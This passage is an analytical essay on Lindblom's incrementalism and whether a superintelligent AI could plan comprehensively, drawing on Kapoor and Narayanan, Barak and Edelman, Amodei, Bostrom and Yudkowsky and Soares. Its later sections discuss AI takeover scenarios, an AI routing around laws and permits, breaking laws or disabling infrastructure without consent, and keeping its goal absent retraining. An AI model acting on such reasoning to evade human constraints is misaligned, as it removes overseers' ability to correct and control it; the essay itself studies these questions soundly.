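Robert Goodin and Ilmar Waldner challenged the claim that officials learn from trial and error, which had seemed the safest part of incrementalism. In a 1979 article on "thinking big, thinking small, and not thinking at all", they argued that officials can learn nothing from a trial without a theory to interpret its result. *Policy Adoption* similarly argues that unless officials choose their small changes at random, they need some causal theory to guide the choice and indicate the likely effects.

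Suppose a city starts sending nurses to visit elderly people at home, hoping to keep them out of hospital, and hospital admissions rise in the first year. The visits may have failed, or the nurses may have found illnesses that nobody had noticed, in which case admissions should later fall. The first-year figure fits both explanations, so the city needs some idea of how the visits work to know what else to measure and how long to wait.

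Waiting for results is especially difficult when effects take years to appear. Suppose a pesticide takes ten years to seep down to the wells, and a farm ministry raises the permitted dose by 5 per cent a year because each year's water tests are clean. By the time the first increase reaches the wells, the permitted dose is 63 per cent higher than at the start, and nearly ten more years' worth of pesticide is already seeping down. The ministry has followed Lindblom's advice at every step, but its years of clean tests were no evidence that the increases were safe.

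Thresholds can also cause a small trial to miss the benefit of a larger change. A bus company that runs a bus every sixty minutes may try one every fifty and gain no passengers. It could reasonably conclude that frequency does not matter. But if a bus came every ten minutes, people could stop looking at the timetable, and many more of them might travel.

Lindblom had said in 1959 that past steps reduce the need for theory, and this objection shows that he put it too strongly. But his defenders reasonably reply that a comprehensive planner needs theory even more. A rough theory may be enough to run the home visits as a trial, because the city only has to know roughly what to measure. It would be far from adequate for designing a complete health service on paper, because the city would have to know how nurses, hospitals, families and patients would all respond.

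Better theory therefore helps both methods. It makes trials more informative, and very good theory makes some trials unnecessary. An official who knew how fast the pesticide moved through the soil could stop the increases in the first year.

### When the budget allows only one attempt

In 1980 the political scientist Ian Lustick used objections of this kind to explain when disjointed incrementalism works. He argued that its usefulness depends on the "task environment", roughly the kind of problem an organisation faces. According to Atkinson's summary, small steps work well where the factors decision-makers must consider vary continuously, without thresholds or sharp jumps. They are not always a sound strategy where a decision can't be divided into manageable parts, or where the budget rules out trial and error.

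Atkinson gives large weapons purchases as an example of a decision that can't be divided into smaller steps. A navy can't buy a tenth of an aircraft carrier as a trial. The condition about budgets is different, because a decision might be divisible and still cost too much to repeat. If each attempt at a new irrigation scheme has a one in four chance of success, a government will need four attempts on average. A government that can afford only one has a three in four chance of failing. It would do better to spend part of the money on studying the site first, if the study improves the odds enough.

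Lindblom could accept most of this. He wrote in 1965 that "a general endorsement" of partisan mutual adjustment "seems as misplaced as a general condemnation", and he took a similar view of disjointed incrementalism. Atkinson observes that Lindblom left others to specify when each would work. Lustick's conditions are best understood as limits on Lindblom's theory, and they hold up well as limits.

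They do not show that comprehensive planning works in the remaining cases. Atkinson describes a 2003 classification of decision-making styles by Michael Howlett and M. Ramesh, who think incrementalism suits relatively simple policy settings in which decision-makers face tight constraints. In complex settings, they find, decision-makers often abandon small steps, but instead of returning to comprehensive planning, they turn to methods that take into account many actors whose choices are not automatically coordinated.

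This seems to contradict Lindblom, partly because he uses the word "complex" differently. Lindblom mostly meant the number of factors to analyse. Howlett and Ramesh also mean the number of parties and levels of government involved. An official who finds a good small step may still be unable to coordinate those parties and governments.

### Trials that have lasting consequences

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning respectively at Berkeley, doubted in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) that social policy allows any experiments in the scientist's sense. They distinguished the "tame" problems for which science had developed its methods, such as solving an equation, from the "wicked" problems of social policy. A chess player can try a line of play on a spare board and then reset the pieces, but a city that builds a motorway to see how it works cannot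 then restore the neighbourhood.

Every attempt to solve a wicked problem has consequences that may last for generations. It spends money that can't be recovered and changes people's lives, and any attempt to repair the damage has further consequences.

Rittel and Webber also objected to small steps because an improvement at a low level can make a larger improvement harder. In their example, an office computerises an administrative procedure. The procedure becomes cheaper and easier to run but more expensive to change, so the office may keep a bad structure because it has made that structure efficient. Researchers now study similar effects as path dependency, and *Assessing incrementalism* reports that theories of path dependency have challenged one of incrementalism's basic assumptions.

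American health insurance fits the pattern. Employers began to offer more of it during the Second World War, when the government controlled wages but allowed such benefits. Later decisions built on the arrangement, though no early step looked like a choice of national health system. *Policy Adoption* notes that when the Clinton administration tried to design a national programme in the 1990s, the country's extensive reliance on insurance through employers restricted what it could propose.

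Incrementalists can reasonably answer that lasting consequences are a reason to take smaller steps, but this protects only against damage that grows with the size of the step. A city that cannot undo a motorway, for example, can build one section before committing itself to twelve, or try a bus lane that it can easily remove. Taking smaller steps would not have alerted anyone to the trouble with employer insurance, which came from how the steps accumulated.

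Rittel and Webber's article gives little support to comprehensive planning either. Its central claim is that the search for a scientific basis for social policy is bound to fail. A wicked problem has no definitive description, because how people define the problem depends on the kind of solution they have in mind. People who think of homelessness as a shortage of houses will gather different facts from people who think of it as a failure of mental health care. There is also no objective definition of equity, and no public good that everyone accepts, by which to judge the options. A planner who had to settle the problem and the goals before starting would therefore be unable to start.

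Much of this concerns disagreement between people, so it would remain however much a planner knew. More knowledge would help with the narrower objection about lasting consequences. A planner who could reliably simulate the motorway could test a plan before building anything, much as a chess player can try moves on a spare board.

### Conditions that favour each method

The objections that survive lead to different remedies, so the right-hand column of the table states which one each condition calls for.

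| Feature of the problem | Favours small steps | Favours another approach |
|---|---|---|
| Present policy | It is tolerable, or is getting worse slowly | It is failing faster than small steps can correct: take a large step |
| Good options | They lie close to present policy | They lie far away: make a rough survey first, then study the promising ones |
| Size of commitment | Each part is useful on its own | Nothing works below a threshold: estimate the threshold, then commit enough or stay out |
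| Results of a trial | They come quickly and have a clear meaning | They are slow or ambiguous: develop a theory before relying on trials |
| Cost of a mistake | Officials can afford it and reverse it | It is lasting, or uses up the budget: study more beforehand |
| Past experience | The problem and the tools are familiar | Either is new: look for evidence other than the record of past steps |

A single problem can require a large step and also make that step risky. A new energy system may not work at all without a very large commitment, but its effects on prices and employment are too uncertain for anyone to commit that much with confidence. Small steps would then fail, and a large one would risk an expensive and lasting mistake.

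## The argument that an AI would face the same limits

An AI that had to rebuild a country's energy supply would face this difficulty too, unless its intelligence offered a way out. The argument that it would not has four premises:

1. An agent with a large social goal has to act through legislatures, agencies, firms and the people in them.
2. Governments, which act through the same institutions, usually do better by small, corrected steps than by comprehensive plans.
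3. The main reasons for this lie in the world, so they hold for a planner of any intelligence.
4. The AI would act in that same world.

The conclusion is that the AI would also have to work mostly by small steps, and that superior intelligence would add much less to its power than it does in chess. The first claim does not imply the second. Social Security grew into a vast programme largely through small steps, so an AI might work incrementally and still achieve far more than any ministry.

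Dror and Lustick pointed out that small steps serve governments well only under certain conditions. But the premise most open to doubt is that the reasons for taking small steps come from the world rather than from the planner, because Lindblom based many of his reasons on the limits of human minds.

### Sorting the five reasons

Each of the five reasons for small steps combines something about minds with something about the world.

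| Reason for small steps | What better machines relax | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can finish the analysis | Limits of attention and time, and the cost of studying each option | Facts that nobody has recorded |
| People can agree without ranking their values | The labour of finding a policy that suits many parties | Other people's conflicting aims, and their power to refuse |
| Past steps are the best guide | The difficulty of learning from a long, scattered record | The lack of any record for untried policies, and people's reactions to them |
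| Mistakes show early and do less damage | Some of the difficulty of telling which change did the harm | The wait for results, and damage that nobody can undo |
| Many parties notice more than one analyst does | The difficulty of tracing side effects | What people know and will not tell |

The argument that analysis can never be finished weakens the most when applied to an AI. Suppose a machine could study a million versions of a housing law every second. If the law had 20 optional provisions, the machine would get through every version in about a second. With 30 provisions it would take 18 minutes, and with 60 it would take about 36,500 years. Complete analysis therefore stays out of reach, as Lindblom said in 1979, but the machine hardly needs it, because it can rule out whole groups of bad versions at once and study the rest much more thoroughly than a ministry could.

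Missing information is a harder problem, though some of it exists and is only scattered across different places. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, imagine files in a Nebraska field office that would become valuable if combined with statistics from Florida and national data near Washington. They think language models could do a remarkable amount of this work once the files are machine-readable. But no file records the price at which a farmer would let a power line cross her land, and she may not know it herself until somebody makes an offer.

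Some records are also false. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated harvests, the central authorities took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Farrell and Shalizi expect that officials whose careers are at stake would also slant what they write for a language model. A very capable analyst would catch some of these falsehoods by comparing sources, but only if an honest source exists.

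The argument for catching mistakes early still mostly applies to an AI, because it depends on waiting to see results. Nobody can observe how a new grid copes with a hard winter until one comes. An AI with a good enough model of the grid could skip some trials, but it would first need data to show that the model was good enough.

### Capability and power

The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), give the best-known version of the argument that AI's limits come from outside the machine. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that comparing human and machine intelligence diverts attention from power, which is what matters for AI's effects. An AI might design an excellent energy system but have no more power to build it than a consultant has.

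Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* divide the path from a new method to its social effects into four stages. Researchers invent a method, firms build products from it, individuals start to use them, and organisations, laws and norms adapt. Something slows each stage. For example, products have to be reliable as well as impressive, and users have to learn what they are good for. Organisations may also have to change, as factories did before they got much out of electricity. Narayanan expects the transformative effects of AI to unfold over decades.

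Kapoor and Narayanan's argument comes closest to Lindblom's when they discuss experiments. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, and losing games did no harm. Self-driving cars also improved by driving and learning from it, but this took more than twenty years because developers could extend the driving only as far as safety allowed. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that new knowledge of economic policy will require experiments on people and organisations, and that societies will not let anyone run as many of these as they like.

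*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up the two published in September 2025, addresses the possibility that AI systems will improve themselves. They reply that the bottlenecks are external, so a better technical design would not remove them, and impacts would be slow even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly. One of their examples is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the costs of failing to modernise it are now obvious. A cleverer adviser would help little there if the obstacle is getting institutions to act on what they already know.

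But they also write that many of the limits on AI systems "are (and should be) external", and they call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. A law that requires a human signature on every permit limits an AI only as long as people keep the law and read what they sign. Such limits are weaker evidence about what an AI could do than physical limits like the length of a winter.

### Long plans in a noisy world

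A different argument would hold even if every institution cooperated. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), compare a firm whose human chief executive has AI engineers and advisers with a firm made up entirely of AI. They grant that the AI would process information much better than any person, but they doubt that an AI chief executive would have much advantage, because better processing helps less the further ahead an executive plans.

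They compare this to the weather. An elaborate model beats a simple one by a wide margin a few days ahead, but its lead shrinks with distance until neither does better than the average for the season. In a chaotic system, where small errors grow exponentially, the loss is severe. Let *e* be the error in the planner's first measurements, *E* the largest error the plan can tolerate, and *d* the time in which errors double. The plan then stays usable for

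*T* = *d* · log₂(*E*/*e*)

If errors double every month, a planner who measures a thousand times more accurately can forecast only about ten months further ahead. Barak and Edelman say that they use "chaotic" loosely, and much of energy policy is more predictable than this. Demand for heating in January, for example, is easier to predict five years ahead than fuel prices, which may be close to unpredictable.

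Barak and Edelman also offer some evidence from Swedish army entrance tests, which measured men's cognitive ability before their careers. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored 6.7 on average and doctors 7.4, although the executives earned three times as much. They infer that long-range leadership depends less on raw information processing than medicine does.

This is weak evidence about an AI. In the same figures, the heads of large companies outscored those of companies with 10 to 24 employees, who averaged 5.8, so ability may matter. All the scores lie within the ordinary human range, so they are a poor guide to an agent far outside it. Chief executives also spend much of their time getting other people to go along with them, so their scores may reflect the importance of consent rather than how predictable the future is.

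One reader commented under the essay that an AI needs only one long-range strategy that works, whereas Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such strategy. This is logically correct, but the AI would also have to recognise the winning strategy in advance, which unpredictability makes difficult.

The more serious gap in the argument is that an agent can steer without forecasting far ahead. A driver who can't predict the traffic an hour from now can still cross a city by watching the road. Unpredictability therefore counts against long fixed plans, as Lindblom thought, but it does not show that a fast and observant agent would achieve little. Barak and Edelman answer that people would have their own AI for short-range work and could correct course just as well. Much then depends on whether the people who oppose the AI have comparable systems that serve them faithfully.

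### What has to accompany intelligence

Barak and Edelman concentrate on prediction, while Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, considers a wider range of limits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He borrows an idea from economics: an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Intelligence also depends on other factors, which become the constraint when intelligence is plentiful. Amodei lists five: the speed of the outside world, the supply of data, the complexity of systems that nobody can predict, the constraints that people impose, and the laws of physics.

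A sum shows how the speed of the outside world could limit a planner. Suppose a programme needs *A* years of analysis and *W* years of waiting for votes, construction and results. If an AI does the analysis *s* times faster, the programme takes

*T* = *W* + *A*/*s*

If a ten-year programme consists of two years of analysis and eight of waiting, an AI that thinks a hundred times faster would shorten it to just over eight years, and no further increase in thinking speed could bring it below eight.

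Amodei, however, expects the waiting to shorten over time as an AI finds ways around the other constraints, for instance by building instruments to collect missing data or by improving the clinical trial system. In the energy programme, an AI might draft a bill that passes at the first attempt, or find a design that uses existing routes and needs fewer permits. Amodei therefore rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little.

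Amodei doubts that an AI could run a whole economy from the centre, and thinks that governments should not hand over economic policy even if it could. But several East Asian economies grew by about 10 per cent a year in the late twentieth century after their planners adopted a few important policies, such as promoting exports, and Amodei thinks AI finance ministers might match or exceed that rate. Relying on a few such policies is closer to Lindblom's strategic analysis than to comprehensive planning, though growth that fast would still be an enormous change.

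The constraints that people impose differ from the others on the list because they depend partly on the AI's own restraint. Amodei assumes that a well-behaved AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get around these constraints. A badly behaved AI would be limited by them only where somebody could enforce them.

### How much of this comes from Lindblom

Most of these arguments resemble Lindblom's but do not derive from it. Kapoor and Narayanan start from theories of how innovations spread. Barak and Edelman draw on computer science and forecasting, and do not mention Lindblom. Amodei's closest link is to Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that markets use local knowledge that no central planner can collect. Amodei also reports an objection from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, that companies such as Walmart and Uber may now know more about consumers than any decentralised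 process could. If so, Hayek's point about local knowledge may need revising, and so may Lindblom's confidence in many separate watchdogs.

Farrell and Shalizi argue from Simon and from Lindblom's 1965 book on mutual adjustment, which treats central coordination as only the small, visible part of all coordination. They object to the hope that AI could replace a bureaucracy by carrying out orders from the top without distortion. Officials at all levels have to choose between goals that have no common measure, and faster computing does not provide one.

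### An agent with one goal

This objection applies less to some possible AIs than to governments. A government has to weigh employment against prices and farmers against towns, but an AI might have a single settled goal. The formula for comprehensive planning would then have only one term, and the AI would have no weights to find. It would not have to discover what matters by comparing policies, as Lindblom's official does, and it would not be divided over its goals, as the legislature is.

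Other people's values still matter to the AI wherever it needs their help. Its problem is to find the policy *p* that does the following:

maximise *v*(*p*), subject to *u*ⱼ(*p*) ≥ *u*ⱼ(0) for every party *j* whose agreement it needs

Here *v* is progress towards the AI's goal, *u*ⱼ is how well party *j* fares by its own standards, and 0 is the outcome for that party if it refuses. The AI only has to find out what each party will accept, without deciding how much one party's loss counts against another's gain. Lindblom showed that parties can accept the same policy for opposed reasons. This simplifies the AI's task, but it leaves every necessary party with a veto.

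A government owes something to the families in the path of a power line, even if they have no lawyer. An AI with one goal would consider people whose agreement it does not need only if that goal included their welfare, or if somebody with a veto spoke up for them.

A single goal may also contain several. "Rebuild the energy supply" does not settle how much reliability to give up for a lower price. The War Production Board, which managed American industry in the Second World War, had about as clear a purpose as an agency can have, but Farrell and Shalizi recall that it had to trade military needs against civilian ones. A goal such as "build as many megawatts as possible" would avoid most of these choices, but few people would share it, so more of them would refuse to cooperate with the AI.

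A settled goal also helps in programmes that outlast the leaders who began them. An AI could keep the same goal for decades if nobody retrained or replaced it, but the legislatures and firms it worked through would keep changing theirs.

### Speed and many copies

Amodei imagines millions of copies of one system, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed. Small steps need not slow such an AI down if it takes them very often. For example, it could revise electricity tariffs daily, while a ministry revises them once a year. An AI has no budget cycle of its own, but a ministry that pays for its power lines does.

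Thinking faster helps an AI least where each trial has to build on the one before. If a trial takes a year to show results, ten successive trials take ten years, however fast the planner thinks. Copies of the AI could run ten different trials in ten towns at once and learn within a year which did best. But they would need ten willing towns, and they could not use the results of one trial to design the others.

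Copies would also reduce the trouble that Lindblom saw in dividing up work, since subordinates with the same goal would have less reason to mislead their superiors. But they would make poor watchdogs for one another because they may all miss the same thing, although developers could reduce that risk by training some of them differently. The churchmen noticed the empty pews because they cared about churchgoing, and a copy whose only concern is energy would have no reason to check church attendance.

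### Replies to Kapoor and Narayanan

The fullest reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), disputes the evidence for slow adoption. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Kapoor and Narayanan had listed about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about individuals, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most still relied on methods decades old. The AI Futures Project replies that hospitals and courts are among the most cautious users, and that the boldest users will set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt such tools.

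The example of the doctors shows that AI can bypass an institution when one person is free to consult the AI, but not that it can do so when many people have to agree. A minister can ask a chatbot for an energy policy this afternoon, but a new power line will still need permits and land. The reply is therefore convincing about how soon AI will influence decisions, but less convincing about how soon those decisions will change anything large.

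The AI Futures Project also has an answer to this. It expects the decisive adoption to happen inside AI companies, which face little regulation and already use their own models for research. Governments and armed forces would come next. Once a company had an AI far beyond human ability, it could use it to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. The dispute then becomes one about persuasion and bargaining, since on this view the AI would get its way by winning other people's consent.

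It also questions whether learning from the world has to be slow. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the twenty years that self-driving cars took reflect their inefficient learning from data. An AI that learned more from each example might gain much social knowledge from the hundreds of millions of conversations that ChatGPT had each day. This is a good objection to any fixed speed limit on learning, but it has less force for untried policies, because no conversations record their results.

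Kapoor and Narayanan reply in their guide that the two sides are talking past each other. Their critics treat self-improving AI as central, but Kapoor and Narayanan hardly discuss it because they think it would leave the external bottlenecks in place. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully beat trained human teams at forecasting political events, a prediction that already looks doubtful. Their argument about institutions does not depend on it, since a ministry can have an excellent forecast and still lack the votes to act on it.

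The journalist Derek Thompson called Kapoor and Narayanan's essay one of the best and wisest pieces of writing on AI, but he disagrees with them about risk. By their account of his 2026 response, he accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly but regards its risks as unlike those of earlier technologies. Kapoor and Narayanan answer with proposals for making society more resilient. They also acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. The argument from policy science applies to goals that require other people's cooperation. An AI would need landowners, regulators and lenders to agree before it could build a power line, but it might not need their agreement to disable one.

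## The argument that superhuman analysis would make comprehensive planning work

The opposing case is that if comprehensive planning failed because of the limits of human minds, an analyst without those limits might make it work. *Bounded Rationality, Satisficing, Artificial Intelligence, and Decision‐Making in Public Organizations* (Schwarz, Christensen and Zhu, 2022) reports that Simon's work on bounded rationality heavily influenced Lindblom's article. When that article appeared in 1959, the people who could not finish analyzing a complicated policy had filing cabinets and a few slow computers.

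The modest version of this argument holds that governments can now analyse policies much more fully than Lindblom thought possible, but may still have to carry them out in small steps because society reacts to each change in ways nobody fully foresees. An energy planner, for example, would compare thousands of possible grids, build the first line, and then reassess the rest of the plan. Lindblom could have accepted much of this by 1979. The ambitious version holds that a good enough planner would need few corrections and could settle most of the programme at the start.

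Several writers have predicted something close to the ambitious version. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Theory* (2015) describes the bounds in Simon's theory as flexible, because processing power keeps rising and AI brings hidden information within reach. In *Artificial intelligence and the end of bounded rationality*, Shick, Johnson and Fan (2023) ask whether AI will let leaders make fully rational decisions. They answer, as the start of a discussion, that it may help close the gap by collecting and analysing data and suggesting alternatives. These tasks cover much of the root method, but not weighing one value against another. Bullock and colleagues go further in a 2025 paper that *AI as Social Technology* criticises. They imagine a "single, vast AGI system" that could do all of a bureaucracy's tasks. By AGI they mean AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of decision.

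Such a system would still have bounds. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies Simon's theory to artificial agents, which also have to settle for a good-enough course of action. But a system with bounds can still outperform people. A chess program beats every human player without examining anywhere near every line of play.

### Proposals for AI in government

Officials already use language models for parts of the work. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, describes a 2024 demonstration in which a civil service tool called Redbox analysed a document about problems with the National Grid and summarised the energy regulator's ideas for improving it. Nesta, an innovation charity, wants governments to be more ambitious. It asks what a "brain" for the whole of government would look like, and whether a working simulation of the public sector, or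 "digital twin", could test policies.

Mulgan (2026) makes the fullest of these proposals in *Knowledge Twins*. He argues that every ministry already acts on some model of cause and effect, but that ministries outside economics rarely have to show theirs to anyone. A knowledge twin would set out in public what a ministry thinks its actions do. It would rely heavily on the government's own language models to synthesise research, current data and the practical knowledge of people in the field. For example, an energy ministry might state how many households it expects to buy heat pumps because of a given subsidy. Critics could question the figure beforehand and compare it with sales afterwards.

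Mulgan's scheme belongs with the modest version, because he wants ministries to keep learning as results come in. It would also help Lindblom's watchdogs, who could see which effects the ministry had left out. But it depends on data that may not exist. Mulgan mentions that even Britain's labour market figures have recently been unreliable.

In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) describes the human process that AI would have to improve on. More than once she saw four men in Downing Street produce a policy overnight for announcement the next morning. Her main example is a £3.7 billion reform of probation in England and Wales, which the Ministry of Justice launched in 2014 without a pilot. The ministry paid 21 private companies partly by results, but reoffending figures take two years to produce and nobody could attribute them to a particular company. The ministry had forecast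 £10.4 billion in economic benefits. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the average number of offences per reoffender rose by 22 per cent, and ending the contracts early cost £467 million.

A tool that reliably prompted the ministry to say how it would measure success could have saved a lot of money. But probation staff had objected, and Gilbert thinks that anyone working directly in the field could have explained the flaw. The ministry failed to use analysis that people could already do, so the case is weak evidence about what superhuman analysis would add. An incrementalist can also cite the case, since the reform was a large step that nobody had tried out.

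Using AI also requires choosing how to use it. In *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (2026), Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle ran 63 United Nations documents through four methods of AI analysis. They found no technical criterion for choosing among the methods, because the choice trades speed and cost against depth and oversight, and someone has to decide how much each of those matters.

### Comparing every package

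Computing has changed the root method most at the step where the official compares all the options. Suppose the energy planner has 20 policy instruments, such as a carbon price, a heat-pump subsidy and a time limit on planning appeals, each with five possible settings. That makes 5²⁰ packages, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. A machine that scores a billion packages a second could score them all in about 26 hours. With 40 instruments, the same machine would need about 290 billion years.

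Faster machines barely help. A machine a thousand times faster would still need 290 million years for the 40 instruments, and in the original 26 hours it could handle only four more instruments than the first machine.

The planner's search is much easier if the 40 instruments fall into eight groups of five that don't affect one another, because it can then find the best settings for each group separately. Each group has 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations, so there are only 25,000 cases in total, which an ordinary laptop could score almost instantly. Knowing how the problem divides helps far more here than any plausible increase in computing speed.

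These calculations assume that the planner can score each package correctly. Suppose that all the packages are equally good and that each score contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of σ. If the planner compares five packages, the best score will overstate that package's value by a little over 1σ on average. If it compares 9.5 × 10¹³ packages, the average overestimate is nearly 8σ. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Real packages share many of their errors, which makes the effect smaller, and a careful planner would discount scores that looked too good. But if the planner's model is poor, the more packages it searches, the more likely it is to pick one because the model overrates it.

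### Problems that nearly come apart

Few policy problems divide into groups as neatly as this. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Simon described a weaker property, near-decomposability, which he thought was common in nature and in organisations. A system is nearly decomposable when its parts affect each other strongly within groups and only weakly across them.

Simon's example was a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the building starts out unevenly heated, the cubicles within a room soon reach the same temperature, while differences between rooms last much longer. Over a few minutes, an analyst can study each room almost as if the others did not exist. Over a day, the rooms do affect one another, but the analyst needs to know only the average temperature of each room.

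The same idea applies to the 40 instruments. Let *x*₁ to *x*₈ be the settings chosen for the eight groups, and write the score of a whole package as

score = *v*₁(*x*₁) + *v*₂(*x*₂) + … + *v*₈(*x*₈) + *r*

Here *r* is the amount the groups add to or subtract from one another's results. If *r* always lies between −ε and ε, a planner that ignores it and chooses the best settings for each group will end up at most 2ε below the best possible package. In the worst case, the interactions subtract ε from the package it chose and would have added ε to the best one. The planner therefore loses little by treating the groups separately when their interactions are weak.

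Some links between groups are strong but simple. If the eight groups draw on one budget, each affects the others only through the total it spends. The planner can therefore work out the best result for each group at each of 100 levels of spending, and then look for the best way to divide the money. This takes fewer than 100,000 steps.

Ordinary governments benefit from near-decomposability as well. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) cites Simon's view that organisations help people overcome their limits partly by letting them specialise and then combine their work. If a problem divides neatly into separate groups of instruments, eight departments can handle a group each, and a superhuman planner would add little. If every instrument strongly affects every other, even the planner can't examine all the packages, although it may still find a good one. Its advantage is probably greatest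 between these extremes, where there are too many links for committees to follow but few enough to model. Heat pumps may be such a problem, because one department subsidises them, a regulator sets the price of the electricity they use, and local councils decide where the new substations go.

Some evidence suggests that governments miss gains of this sort. The Political Quarterly blog describes models that capture links between policies, such as those between schooling and children's health services. It cites research on Colombia in which better allocation of 10 per cent of public funds could improve the government's performance against its targets by up to 50 per cent. That figure is an upper limit and counts only what the government had chosen to measure.

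The planner still has to find out which instruments affect each other in the real world. Forty instruments form 780 pairs, and computing alone can't reveal which of those pairs are linked. Wildavsky thought this knowledge was the scarcest of all. Machines that are good at combining scattered records might find many links that no department has noticed, but they would have trouble with instruments that nobody has ever used together.

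### Routes that people cannot foresee

So far the planner has chosen from a list of instruments, but it might also think of policies that nobody had considered. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) includes "strategizing" among six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes strategizing as the power to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition. An AI that lacked this power might be able to develop it by using strong skills in another area, such as AI research.

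Bostrom defines an AI's superpowers relative to other agents. An AI has the strategizing superpower only if it plans much better than its opponents, so it could lose the superpower without becoming less intelligent if those opponents got good AI advisers. The definition also doesn't specify how much intelligence would be enough. It describes an agent that can overcome opposition, but the dispute is over whether better analysis would produce such an agent.

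In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who want a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, argue that superhuman analysis would make comprehensive planning work. A person who plays a top chess program can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to be in much the same position against a superintelligent AI, which might also use methods that people did not know were possible, as Europeans did when they used guns against the Aztecs.

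This is a serious problem for the argument that an AI would be slow to rebuild an energy supply because every known route depends on a slow legislature or a permit office. That argument covers only routes that people have thought of. If an AI invented a very cheap battery, for example, some of the disputed power lines and their permits might become unnecessary. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* likewise concludes that the limits of prediction are real but put little meaningful upper bound on what AI could do.

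The comparison with chess is limited, however, because an AI can't practise against a real legislature as AlphaZero practised against itself, and a chess player doesn't need the opponent's permission to move. Unforeseen routes seem most likely where a technical discovery would be enough, or where the AI can act without anyone's agreement. If the law requires a vote, the AI has to win it, find a plan that doesn't need one, or break the law. The argument from unforeseen routes is therefore a good reason not to be confident that an AI would be slow, but a much weaker reason to be confident that it would be fast.

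### Exact goals and checkable steps

Conditions for superhuman analysis are about as good in mathematics as they could be. An AI can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Suppose an AI uses Lean to prove a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to prove for a century.

Such a proof would support the opposing case in one respect, by showing that the century of failed attempts was poor evidence that no proof existed. The failure of many housing policies may be equally poor evidence that no good housing policy exists.

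But a mathematical conjecture is unusually well suited to a machine. Its statement is exact, so everyone agrees on what would count as success. A failed attempt uses only time and computing power, and it leaves the problem unchanged. Above all, people can check a proof with a computer even if they could never have found it, so they do not have to trust the AI's judgement. Policy problems vary widely in how far they share these features.

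| Problem | Is the goal exact? | How can people check an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a mathematical conjecture | Yes | A computer checks every step in advance |
| Choosing which power stations run in the next hour | Nearly: meet demand at the lowest cost, within safety limits | By calculation in advance, and by meters within minutes |
| Setting taxes to reduce inequality | Only once somebody picks a measure and sets other aims aside | Partly by simulation, then by years of tax returns |
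| Reducing juvenile delinquency | No: people disagree about what matters most | By years of records that are hard to interpret |

Grid operators already use computers to choose which power stations run, which is close to comprehensive planning in a narrow area, and it works. Braybrooke and Lindblom allowed for this by recommending full analysis for small, well-understood decisions. Superhuman analysis would probably bring more decisions into that class. These could include much of the engineering in an energy programme, such as working out whether the grid would survive the loss of any one line. The class would still exclude the question of whether a line should cross a valley that people love, however well the planner understood the valley.

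The tax example is a thought experiment from *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (Mökander and Schroeder, 2024), in which a state uses AI to design tax policy with the single aim of reducing economic inequality. Mökander and Schroeder conclude that this is possible, but only by excluding competing political values. They also think it would override citizens' sense of what they owe one another. The AI would learn partly from large experiments on real taxpayers, so even this kind of planning would rely partly on trial and error.

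One important benefit, according to Mökander and Schroeder, is that the state would have to define its aims precisely, and the public could then debate them. But in one of Lindblom's examples, legislators could settle the budget for inspecting tax returns because they did not first have to agree on what the inspections were for. An AI that required them to write down a common goal might make the policy easier to criticise but also harder to pass.

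### Optimising the wrong thing

Some critics think better calculation can make decisions worse. Jemielniak, in *The Optimization Trap*, argues that AI often makes organisations less rational even while it improves their predictions. In his sense, a rational organisation picks the best means to a given end, but also notices when its categories do not fit a case and asks whether its target is worth pursuing.

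He describes four ways in which AI weakens these abilities. First, it pursues a measurable substitute for the real goal. A widely used American health algorithm estimated patients' needs from what their care had cost. Less had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Second, AI leaves out the context of individual cases. Some automated welfare systems turned away people who clearly qualified, and a homeless person could be rejected for lacking a fixed address. Third, people defer to the machine. In experiments, operators with automated aids followed wrong advice and missed problems that the aids had not flagged. Fourth, an organisation that gets precise answers is less likely to ask whether it posed the right question.

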